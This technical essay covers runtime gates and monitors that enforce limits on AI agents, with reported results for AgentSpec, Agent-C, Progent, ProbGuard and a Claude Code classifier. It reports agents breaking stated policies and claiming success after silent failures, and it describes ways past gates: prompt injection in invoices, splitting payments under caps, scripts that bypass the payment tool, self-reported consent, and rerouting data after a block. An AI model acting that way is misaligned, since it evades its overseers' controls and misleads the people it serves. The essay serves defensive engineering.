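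These duties don't guarantee sensible numbers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's self-regulator, reports that examinations found firms with unreasonable thresholds and firms that let a trading venue set thresholds without their involvement. FINRA also wants firms to return temporarily adjusted thresholds to their earlier values. Similarly, a manager who raises a supplier's cap in the payments assistant to €900 for one urgent invoice may well forget to lower it again, so the exception should have an expiry date from the start.

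### MCAS and the missing reassessment

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a changed limit needs a new analysis. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. A declared limit set how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that Boeing raised this limit from roughly 0.6 degrees in a ten-second cycle to 2.5 degrees after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first reviewed the system. Boeing also allowed MCAS to activate in more situations. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019.

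HeraldNet reports that Boeing made a key safety assessment before a major change to MCAS and did not re-evaluate the system before certification. According to AVweb, the FAA explained that the change had not triggered another assessment. Boeing told *Seattle Times* reporters Gates, Miletich and colleagues that the FAA had considered the system's "final configuration and operating parameters". These accounts are compatible, since a regulator can know the new value while relying on an analysis of the old one. However, FAA engineers told the press that the team evaluating the aircraft had not known about the higher limit.

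The limit was also the wrong kind for this hazard because it applied to each activation separately. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had countered it, as it did repeatedly on the Lion Air flight in October 2018. The total movement could therefore be much larger than the limit, so Boeing also needed to analyse the cumulative effect.

The people who knew about changes had no general duty to report them to the regulator. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In several cases, Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did not pass on important safety information because nothing required them to. A repeated assessment might not have prevented the crashes, but it would have given engineers another chance to question the design.

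Software can automate the duty by linking each limit to the analyses that used it and marking those analyses out of date when the limit changes. For example, raising the drone's top speed by a third, from 15 to 20 metres per second, increases its stopping distance before margins by more than two thirds, from 28.5 to 48 metres. The old buffer should then no longer be valid for flight.

### Fixed numbers in changing conditions

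Many engineers object that a fixed number is bound to be too strict in some conditions and too loose in others. The drone's fixed 28.5-metre buffer is an example of both. At 5 metres per second the drone can stop in 4.5 metres, so the buffer keeps it away from a 24-metre strip of crops that it could safely photograph. At 20 metres per second the buffer is 19.5 metres too short.

The limit can instead depend on the state of the system. Solving the stopping-distance equation for speed gives the fastest the drone may fly at a distance $d$ from the line:

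$$v_{\max}(d) = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}.$$

This comes to 15 metres per second at 28.5 metres and 8.2 metres per second at 10 metres, again before any margin. Controllers that apply such limits continuously are common in aircraft and robots.

Pilots have long worked with limits of this kind, such as manoeuvring speed, the fastest an aircraft may fly when the pilot makes a full control movement. It varies with the square root of the aircraft's weight, so it is about 11% lower at 80% of the maximum weight. But the limit applies only to a particular kind of manoeuvre, and repeated full movements could break the structure even below that speed. Many pilots believed they were completely protected below it until regulators clarified this after the loss of American Airlines Flight 587.

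A state-dependent limit also relies on more measurements, which someone may be able to manipulate. If the payments cap were three times a supplier's average invoice, a thief could raise it by submitting slightly larger invoices each month. The company could keep €500 as a fixed maximum and use the formula only to lower the cap for suppliers who normally bill less. The drone's operator could also keep a fixed top speed and have the drone land if its position sensor fails. Like a fixed limit, each constant in a formula needs an owner and a recorded reason.

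A fixed token ceiling can stop a language-model agent just before it finishes a difficult task, so some researchers tell the agent about its budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent can query its remaining time and money, and the surrounding program stops it when either runs out. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents to predict whether they can finish within the budget and, if so, how many more tokens they will need. This prediction could help a person decide whether to extend the ceiling, but it should not extend the ceiling automatically, because an agent stuck in a loop may well predict that it is nearly done.

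## Checking each action before it runs

The gate that enforces the payments cap is a short program that mostly looks up the right records. Suppose the supplier Hartmann has received €320 today, and the assistant proposes the call `pay(recipient="Hartmann", amount=200)`. The agent's software sends this call to the gate before anything reaches the bank.

The gate takes only the tool's name and arguments from the model's proposal and looks up everything else itself. It finds Hartmann in the supplier register, collects all of Hartmann's accounts, and uses the ledger to add up today's sent and pending payments to them. The payment fails the check because 320 + 200 is more than the limit of 500.

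The gate can now block the call, change it or escalate it to a person. Changing the amount to €180 would stay within the cap, but the gate would have to report the change, or the assistant would record the invoice as paid in full. Escalating an invoice usually makes more sense than paying part of it.

A payment of €150 would have passed. The gate would have checked the total and reserved the €150 in one indivisible step, so the running total would be correct for the next request.

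Finally, the gate returns the result to the assistant. A message such as "Hartmann has €180 left today; send this invoice to finance" is better than "denied" because it gives the assistant a permitted next step.

### The cap as an AgentSpec rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (conditions that must all be true for it to apply) and an enforcement (the response). In that style, the daily cap looks like this:

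```
rule @daily_cap
trigger Pay
check
  exceeds_daily_cap
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The condition `exceeds_daily_cap` is a predicate, a function that returns true or false. AgentSpec has no built-in running totals, so a developer has to write the predicate in Python. A simplified version reads the cap from the company's record of limits:

```
def exceeds_daily_cap(call):
    spent = ledger.sent_and_pending(call.recipient, bank_day())
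    cap = limits["max_eur_per_recipient_per_bank_day"]
    return spent + call.amount > cap
```

A finance manager can read the rule, but most of the possible mistakes are in the function. The `user_inspection` enforcement pauses the agent and asks a person. AgentSpec can also stop the task, run a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan. The last option again depends on the model's judgement.

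Wang and colleagues tested handwritten AgentSpec rules on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and the driving software Apollo. They gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions. It tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. The researchers claim that AgentSpec intercepts over 90% of unsafe code, but this fits the counts only when two categories in which the agent had written harmless code are excluded. They also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. With the rules in place, Apollo passed every run of eight driving scenarios that had previously led to traffic violations or stuck vehicles.

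### Rules about order

Some rules depend on the order of actions. For example, a shop's customer-service agent should authenticate a customer before it opens an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for rules of this kind. Simplified, its rule for this case requires that whenever the agent opens an order $o$ at step $t$, it has already found a user $u$ who owns that order:

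$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{open}_t(o) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t:\ \mathrm{found}_{t'}(u) \wedge \mathrm{owner}(o) = u.$$

Without the ownership condition, a customer could log in to her own account and read anyone's order. Agent-C looks up an order's owner in the shop's database, through read-only functions that the tool's developers supply.

Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. Agent-C rejects the call if the rules would be broken whatever the agent did next. For example, if the rules require authentication first, an agent that has not authenticated anybody can't open the order. Under the rule "close every file you open", an agent may open a file because it can still close the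 file later. If it tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. Agent-C also discards a call whenever the solver does not confirm that it complies, including when the solver times out.

AgentSpec's predicates can read the agent's history, so a careful programmer could write the authentication rule in AgentSpec too. Kamath and colleagues encoded the shop's policy in both AgentSpec and Agent-C and ran them with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The agent complied with the policy in 84% of tasks under AgentSpec and in all of them under Agent-C. This is the only outside test of AgentSpec among these studies, but a competing team wrote the rules, so the result may reflect their encoding as much as the language.

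Agent-C refuses every call that breaks its version of the policy, so its design nearly guarantees a score of 100%. Its effect on task success is more informative. With Qwen3-32B, success on the shop's tasks rose from 26% to 53%. A task counts as successful only if the agent also followed the policy, so the unprotected agent got no credit for tasks it completed by breaking a rule.

They also added tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted that refund, although its prompt contained the rule against it. Across the 17 forbidden shop tasks, the model took the harmful action in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with Agent-C.

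### Permissions for a single task

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to pay a different account. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defends against this by allowing only the calls that the current task needs. For "pay invoice 4417", the policy might allow only a `pay` call that sends €200 to Hartmann. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule matches.

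A language model writes this policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. The model may propose changes after later tool results, since a task can turn out to need more tools. An SMT solver then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies the change automatically. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, 6% of changes needed approval.

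*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 critique that apparently covers an earlier version of Progent, warns that adversarial tool results may loosen the policy. The approval step addresses this problem only if the approver sometimes refuses. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every request, to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates in those tests are therefore evidence about the rules the model wrote, not the approval step.

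*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that writing policies by hand remains error-prone. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a false amount on a real invoice from Hartmann. Progent's default rejection message is also poorly suited to payments because it tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments". If the company caps only single transfers, this could prompt the assistant to split a €700 payment into two of €350.

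Companies can also use a general policy engine, a program that answers permission requests for many applications. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, is one example. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, and a request that no policy permits fails. The cap would take two lines:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.paid_today + context.amount > 500 };
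```

Cedar does not keep the running total, so the software that calls it has to supply `paid_today` from the ledger and reserve the money afterwards. The main benefit of using Cedar is that the company can apply one policy to the assistant, its other agents and its staff.

### Predicting a violation

A household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on may not have broken any rule yet, but it is at risk of breaking the rule against leaving a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tries to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. The team, which overlaps with AgentSpec's, first released it as *Pro2Guard* (2025).

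ProbGuard describes a run as movement between a small number of states, such as "stove on, robot in kitchen". It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one, and estimates those chances from past runs. If past runs left state $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, went to state $j$ on $n_{ij}$ of them, and could have gone to any of $k_i$ states, the estimate is

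$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

The added 1 prevents the model from treating a possible but unrecorded move as impossible.

For the payments assistant, one state might be "supplier's bank details have just changed". Suppose that in 20 past cases the assistant phoned the supplier 17 times and paid without checking 3 times, and that the company counts paying without checking as unsafe. The estimated risk is 4/22, or 18%. If a phone call always prevents the harm, the chance of staying safe is 82%, so a gate would intervene if it required at least 90% but not if it required 70%. For longer tasks, ProbGuard calculates the chance over every path possible in the model.

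The threshold strongly affects both safety and task completion. With the household robot, stopping the task whenever the estimate fell below 90% cut unsafe runs from 41% to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell from 59% to 10%. In about 87% of runs, the robot neither caused harm nor finished. At a threshold of 50%, unsafe runs fell to 21% and completed tasks to 41%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead of stopping the task gave a better balance (14% unsafe, 48% completed), but the agent can ignore a warning, so this version of ProbGuard cannot force it to stop.

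In driving tests with a 30% threshold, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead. However, in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At a 50% threshold it raised false alarms on 75% of safe runs, and at 70% on all of them.

The researchers learned each model from 30 runs. Their own analysis requires at least 185 runs for a statistical guarantee in driving and at least 530 for the robot, so the tested models lack this guarantee. More runs would not correct a poor choice of states. For example, if the states in the payments model don't record who changed the bank details, the model assigns the same risk to a routine update and a fraudulent one.

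### The developers' results

Each system's own developers produced the figures below. Agent-C's figures come from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. ASB is another set of prompt-injection attacks.

| System | Test and model | Violations without → with | Task success without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot; model not named | Hazardous tasks completed: 0–79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | Safe tasks: 58.6% → 54.3% |
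| Agent-C | τ-bench shop; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% of tasks → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench airline; GPT-5 | 28.7% of tasks → 0% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Progent | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | Successful attacks: 39.9% → 1.0% | Described as maintained |
| Progent | ASB; GPT-4o | Successful attacks: 70.3% → 3.9% | Described as maintained |
| ProbGuard, warning only | Household robot; GPT-4o mini | Unsafe runs: 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% |

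These numbers don't show which system is better, because Progent's are for attacks by outsiders, while Agent-C's are for breaches of a company's policy by an agent that is mostly serving honest customers.

A gate that only evaluates a rule adds little delay. AgentSpec takes 1 to 3 milliseconds to check its conditions, and the agents' tasks last 10 to 25 seconds. ProbGuard takes less than 50 milliseconds for the robot if it calculates the risks in advance, and about 100 for driving. Agent-C raised the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. Part of the increase probably comes from steps that the unprotected agent had skipped, such as authentication. When a gate escalates a payment to a person, the wait for a decision will usually be far longer than any of these delays.

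### When blocking raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a gate increased the number of tasks an agent completed in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations, but its cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request, so the policy holds only if the agent follows it. When the agent breaks the policy, the tool reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that all is well.

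The benchmark grades the final state of the airline's database, so a forbidden cancellation makes the whole task fail. In 78% of the observed failures with GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. Reddy and colleagues added four short checks that read the database before the agent could write to it. The checks covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

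The success rate over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with 750 new runs in each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, in which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The smaller rise in the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

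Blocking helped because it kept the database correct and alerted the agent to a mistake that the tool would not have reported. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent succeeded in all 16 runs with the cancellation gate, which used the airline's own records, and at most once in 16 without it. The right result in such a task is to leave the booking alone, so blocking the cancellation achieves much of what the task requires. In other tasks, the agent still had to find a permitted solution, and Reddy and colleagues did not measure how much the explanation in the rejection message helped.

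The gates varied greatly in quality. The researchers compared each block with the benchmark's correct solution and counted how many had stopped a real mistake. They also audited a fifth gate, for basic-economy fares, that they had left out of the main test.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% |
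| Passenger count | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. But removing it from the set of five lowered success by only 2 percentage points, and removing any of the others raised success by 3 to 6. The evidence that the four gates help as a group is therefore stronger than the evidence about which of them helped.

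Some agents did not recover after a block. In one task the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. The gates fail open so that a crash does not cause a false block.

In the benchmark's shop, the tools already reject many forbidden requests, so gates could add little. Success on eight shop tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a coding error that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

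The benefit to stronger models is less certain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but nobody has replicated that result, and the gain is only slightly larger than its margin of error. Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on τ-bench's airline tasks by only 1.5 points. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their gates on the same 50 tasks, and did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

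### Ways past a gate

A gate checks only the calls that reach it. Shi and colleagues place their checks on tool calls because an agent can affect the outside world only through them, but some tools can do almost anything. If the assistant can run Python and read the bank's access key, a short script can send money without calling `pay`. A gate could inspect the script, as AgentSpec does for its coding agent, but a rule that looks for the delete command `rm` will miss files deleted with Python's own functions. Keeping the key inside the payment tool is safer because no script can read it there.

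The gate also relies on accurate descriptions of the tools. If its author believes that `pay` takes an amount in cents when it takes euros, the gate will approve 500 as a €5 payment and the bank will send €500. Developers can also mislabel a tool as read-only. In its AgentDojo tests, Progent allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, which is reasonable only if the labels are correct. A tool called `read_invoice` that also marks the invoice as approved would change the records that a later payment relies on.

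An attacker or the agent itself may be able to alter the information that a gate relies on. In Agent-C's tests, some policies require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool, `action_confirmed`, that records it. Since the agent calls this tool itself, the record shows only that the agent reported consent. A payments gate should get a manager's approval from a system that the manager logs in to and the assistant can't write to.

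Even accurate records can change between the check and the action. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while it runs. That assumption fails for a company's ledger if the finance team and several copies of the assistant all make payments.

### Who writes the rules

People who know the policy can still encode it badly, as the baggage gate shows. Language models speed up the work but make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the coding agent and the robot after showing it a tenth of the risky cases for each. The coding agent's rules caught 87% of the remaining risky programs. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples and did not cover others that were just as sensitive.

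For the robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering a plant. The paper gives 95.56% as both the precision of these rules and the share of risky cases they caught, so it is unclear how often they blocked safe actions. In driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One rule stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the following distance.

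Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with Agent-C. It translated the shop's written policy into rules that matched the handwritten ones on compliance and task success, although Kamath and colleagues tested this with only one small model on one set of tasks. The policy's detail may have helped, since Wang and colleagues blame vague requirements for most of the safe actions that o1's robot rules blocked. Another system, VeriGuard, has a model write the policy code and then formally verifies the code.

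A company can let a model draft the payments rule, but the head of finance, who owns the cap, should approve it after seeing how it handles specific cases. For example, a payment that brings Hartmann's total to exactly €500 should pass, and one that takes it a cent over should fail, even if it goes to Hartmann's second account. The company can then run the gate for a few weeks without letting it block anything and count the legitimate invoices it would have stopped. A similar trial would have quickly shown that Reddy and colleagues' baggage rule blocked legitimate actions.

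## Which limits a gate can enforce, and how its errors add up

The payments gate can enforce the €500 cap exactly, because it can calculate from the ledger and the proposed amount whether a payment would exceed the cap before any money moves. Many limits cannot be enforced exactly. No gate can make the bank confirm a payment, and a gate can only estimate whether an email contains personal data.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

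*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes only the steps taken so far, and the program might stop at any moment, so every beginning of a run that the monitor allows must itself be acceptable. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can make the run acceptable. These conditions amount to the definition of a safety property that Alpern and Schneider published in 1985.

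In one of his examples, a shop takes a customer's money. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but it can't make the shop serve her, because the shop may do nothing.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property either. It can't enforce the ten-minute deadline for the bank's confirmation, for example, because halting the assistant doesn't stop the clock. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate on the drone, for instance, can refuse a command but can only observe the drone's momentum.

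Other policies concern how different possible runs compare. Suppose the assistant must not reveal anyone's salary through its emails. Whether a remark about next year's budget reveals a salary depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the salaries had been different, but a monitor can observe only what the assistant did write. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding all messages after the program has read a file, though this also blocks harmless messages.

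### Holding actions back

Besides halting a program, a monitor can suppress an action and insert it later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors of this kind, called edit automata. The monitor stores the program's actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out. Once the stored sequence is acceptable, the monitor releases all of it, much as a database commits a transaction.

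This extra power lets edit automata enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For example, the rule that every payment must have a later confirmation is a liveness property. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing both. If the program never issues the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for renewal properties, provided the rule is computable and allows doing nothing. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable by themselves. A series of payments, each confirmed before the next, meets this condition because the run is acceptable again after every confirmation. Under the rule "close every file you open", a program that always opens another file before closing the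 last one does not meet it, because there is never a moment when every file is closed. The monitor would therefore never release anything.

Holding an action back doesn't work if the monitor needs to see how the outside world reacts before it can decide whether to allow the action. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. The payments assistant has the same problem if the confirmation comes from the bank, which confirms only payments it has received. If it comes from the warehouse, which reports that the goods have arrived, the company can hold the payment until then. But the company could equally well write that rule as "no payment before the goods arrive", a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce.

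### Exact gates for irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026 and is still under review, so it deserves some caution, although many of the results it builds on are established and Ray credits them to others.

Ray requires a gate to be *sound* and *transparent*. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every action of a compliant agent through immediately and unchanged. A gate can meet only the first requirement by blocking everything, or only the second by allowing everything.

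When actions are irreversible, a gate can have both qualities only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's records show which histories are still acceptable. The gate then blocks exactly the actions that would make the history unacceptable. For the daily cap, it needs to record one total per recipient.

The proof that no gate can do better relies on transparency, the requirement that a gate not interfere with an agent that complies. The gate must therefore allow any action after which the agent could still comply. If a rule requires every payment to be confirmed later, the gate has to let an unconfirmed payment through, because blocking it could stop an agent that would have confirmed it. If no confirmation follows, the money has already left. Letting the gate substitute another action or decide at random doesn't help.

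Ray's theorem does not apply to edit automata, because Ligatti and colleagues allow the monitor to delay a compliant program's actions and Ray does not. A company that can tolerate delays may therefore be able to enforce more than the theorem suggests.

The company will also want to check its rules before using them, for example to see whether each rule can ever fire, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray describes a class of rules for which a program can always determine this, though it may take a long time. The class includes per-recipient caps, authentication before access, and revocation, as in "after the user withdraws access, send nothing more". In this class, counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and one recipient's counter never affects another's.

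These restrictions shrink the problem in two ways. Once a recipient's total has passed €500, its exact size no longer matters, so an analysis in whole euros has to distinguish only 502 values (0 to 500, and "more"). Recipients also don't affect one another, so if any series of payments can break the cap, a series to a single recipient can, and the analysis has to follow only one recipient instead of an unlimited number. The counters never need resetting, since each recipient gets a new one every day, but a trusted clock has to supply the date.

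In a richer language, the question may have no general answer. Rules that can raise and lower two counters, and test whether each is zero, can imitate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule that fires exactly when a given program halts. No method can determine for every program whether it halts, so no tool can always determine in advance whether such a rule will ever fire. A gate can still enforce the rule one step at a time. If the company let refunds reduce a supplier's running total, its rule would be outside Ray's analysable class, though many rules outside that class are still easy to analyse individually.

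### Limits that need a judge

"Never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list" is a safety property, but no exact test identifies personal data in free text. The gate therefore has to rely on a judge, typically a language model that reads the proposed email and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold.

The gate's miss rate $\beta$ is the share of violating actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate $\alpha$ is the share of permitted actions that it stops. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray applies a classical result in statistics to gates: for a given judge's scores, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. These minimum rates form a frontier, and adjusting the threshold moves the gate along it but can't take the gate below it.

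More information can improve the frontier if the judge can use it. Ray gave three judges 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one request came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than guess. When told the source of each request, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108.

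Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows the trade-off in a commercial product. The coding agent sends risky tool calls to a two-stage gate. A fast filter is biased towards blocking, and a slower model reconsiders the calls it flags.

| Stage | False blocks among 10,000 real tool calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

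The slower model can only release calls the filter would have blocked, so it removes false blocks and adds misses. The 17% miss rate comes from a sample of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

A gate's miss rate also depends on which violations the test includes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the gate missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in one study. On a set of synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the rate on real traffic.

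When violations are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the false-block rate is low. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 emails, of which 20 violate the privacy rule, and the gate has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate. It stops 18 of the 20 violations and 49 of the 980 permitted emails, so 49 of its 67 blocks are wrong. A person who reviews the blocked emails may soon start approving them without reading them.

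### How misses add up over a run

Even a small miss rate matters in a long task because each step gives the gate another chance to err. Let $q$ be the share of proposals that violate the rule and $H$ the number of steps. In each step, the chance that a violation occurs and gets through is $q\beta$. If the steps are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one violation is

$$R = 1 - (1 - q\beta)^H.$$

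With 50 steps, 2% of proposals violating and a 10% miss rate, $q\beta$ is 0.002, and

$$R = 1 - 0.998^{50} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Without a gate, 64% of 50-step runs would contain a violation. A gate that catches nine violations in ten reduces that to almost 10%, but 63% of 500-step runs would still contain an uncaught violation. To get below 1% at 50 steps, the company would need a gate that misses only about 1% of violations.

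False blocks add up too. At a false-block rate of 5%, a 50-step run has an average of 2.5 false blocks, and 92% of such runs have at least one.

The formula assumes that every step has the same rates and that violations and misses are independent from step to step. Real errors probably cluster. For example, a judge that doesn't recognise a Finnish identity number will miss it in every email that contains one. Clustering concentrates the violations in fewer runs, so it lowers $R$ for the same average rates. Whatever the dependence between steps, $R$ can't exceed $Hq\beta$, which is 10% in this example, so the independence assumption makes little difference to the worst case here. It would matter more if $q$ and $\beta$ changed once the gate started blocking.

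### How blocking changes the agent's behaviour

A blocked agent may give up, ask a person, or reword the request and try again. If each attempt at the same violation has an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 27%. Anthropic's gate returns the reason for a block, with an instruction to look for a safer path rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands over to a person.

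For this reason, a company can't predict a gate's performance from recordings of the agent working without one. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that behave identically until something blocks them. After a block, one does nothing harmful, while the other may propose another violation. For example, without a gate, two assistants might each email a customer list to an outside address and then finish. If a gate blocked the email, one would ask the finance team for help and the other would paste the list into a calendar invitation. The company couldn't tell them apart from the recordings, no matter how many it collected or how well it had measured the judge.

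Ray therefore reran an agent with and without gates on AgentDojo, the benchmark of prompt-injection attacks used to test Progent. The agent was a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B. Both conditions used the same tasks and attacks, with 949 runs each.

| | No gate | 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 3B judge, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
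| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge stopped most attacks, but mainly because it blocked most calls of any kind. In the office-work tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls, and task success fell from 26% to 16%. The improvement with the 7B judge could be due to chance. The thresholds differ, so the table doesn't show that a smaller judge is safer.

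A third judge, Gemma 2 9B, had been Ray's reference model in tests on fixed examples. At its strictest setting on the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs. Task success also fell, from 41% to 33%.

In another rerun of 389 pairs, Ray recorded which attacks succeeded in each condition. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action sometimes led the agent into a different attack.

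That explanation is plausible, but these numbers are weaker evidence for it than Ray suggests. The models' behavior varied between runs, even at settings meant to reduce randomness. Without any gate, the same 389 combinations of task and attack produced 45 successes in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Some attacks would therefore have succeeded in only one condition even if the gate had done nothing. Ray does not report a pair-by-pair comparison of two ungated runs, which would show how many.

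### A guarantee that blocking everything can satisfy

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the judge's threshold so that the miss rate comes with a guarantee. The company collects $n$ examples of real violations and has the judge score them. To keep the share of runs with a violation below $\delta$, it sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

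and the brackets mean rounding down. The gate blocks any action that scores at or above the threshold.

Suppose the company has 99 violating emails and wants to miss at most 10% of violations in a single decision, so $H = 1$. Then $k$ is 10, and the threshold is the tenth-smallest score. If a new violation is of the same kind as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the ten lowest, which has a 10% probability. This holds regardless of how the judge works or how its scores are distributed.

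For a run of 50 steps, the method divides the 10% equally, leaving 0.2% for each step. With 99 examples, $k$ is then 0, so no score is low enough to serve as the threshold and the gate blocks everything. This satisfies the guarantee because the gate never misses a violation, but it also makes the gate useless. The company would need at least 499 examples for the method to choose a threshold from the scores, and even that threshold might be so low that almost nothing passes.

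Ray found both problems in tests of 23 judges on 132 short texts from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a target of 5%, every judge's gate blocked everything because there were too few violations to calibrate it. With a target of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

Dividing the risk by the number of steps is very cautious, because it covers the case where the agent proposes a violation at every step. If only 2% of proposals violate the rule, a gate that misses 0.2% of violations lets one through in about 0.2% of 50-step runs, far below the 10% target. The company could instead calibrate the gate on whole recorded runs, which avoids the division. As few as nine runs are enough for a 10% target, but they have to resemble future runs with the gate in place.

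The guarantee is also an average over sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a worse gate. It holds even if steps depend on each other, but not if the kind of violation changes. If blocked agents start to disguise their actions, the old examples no longer represent the violations that reach the judge.

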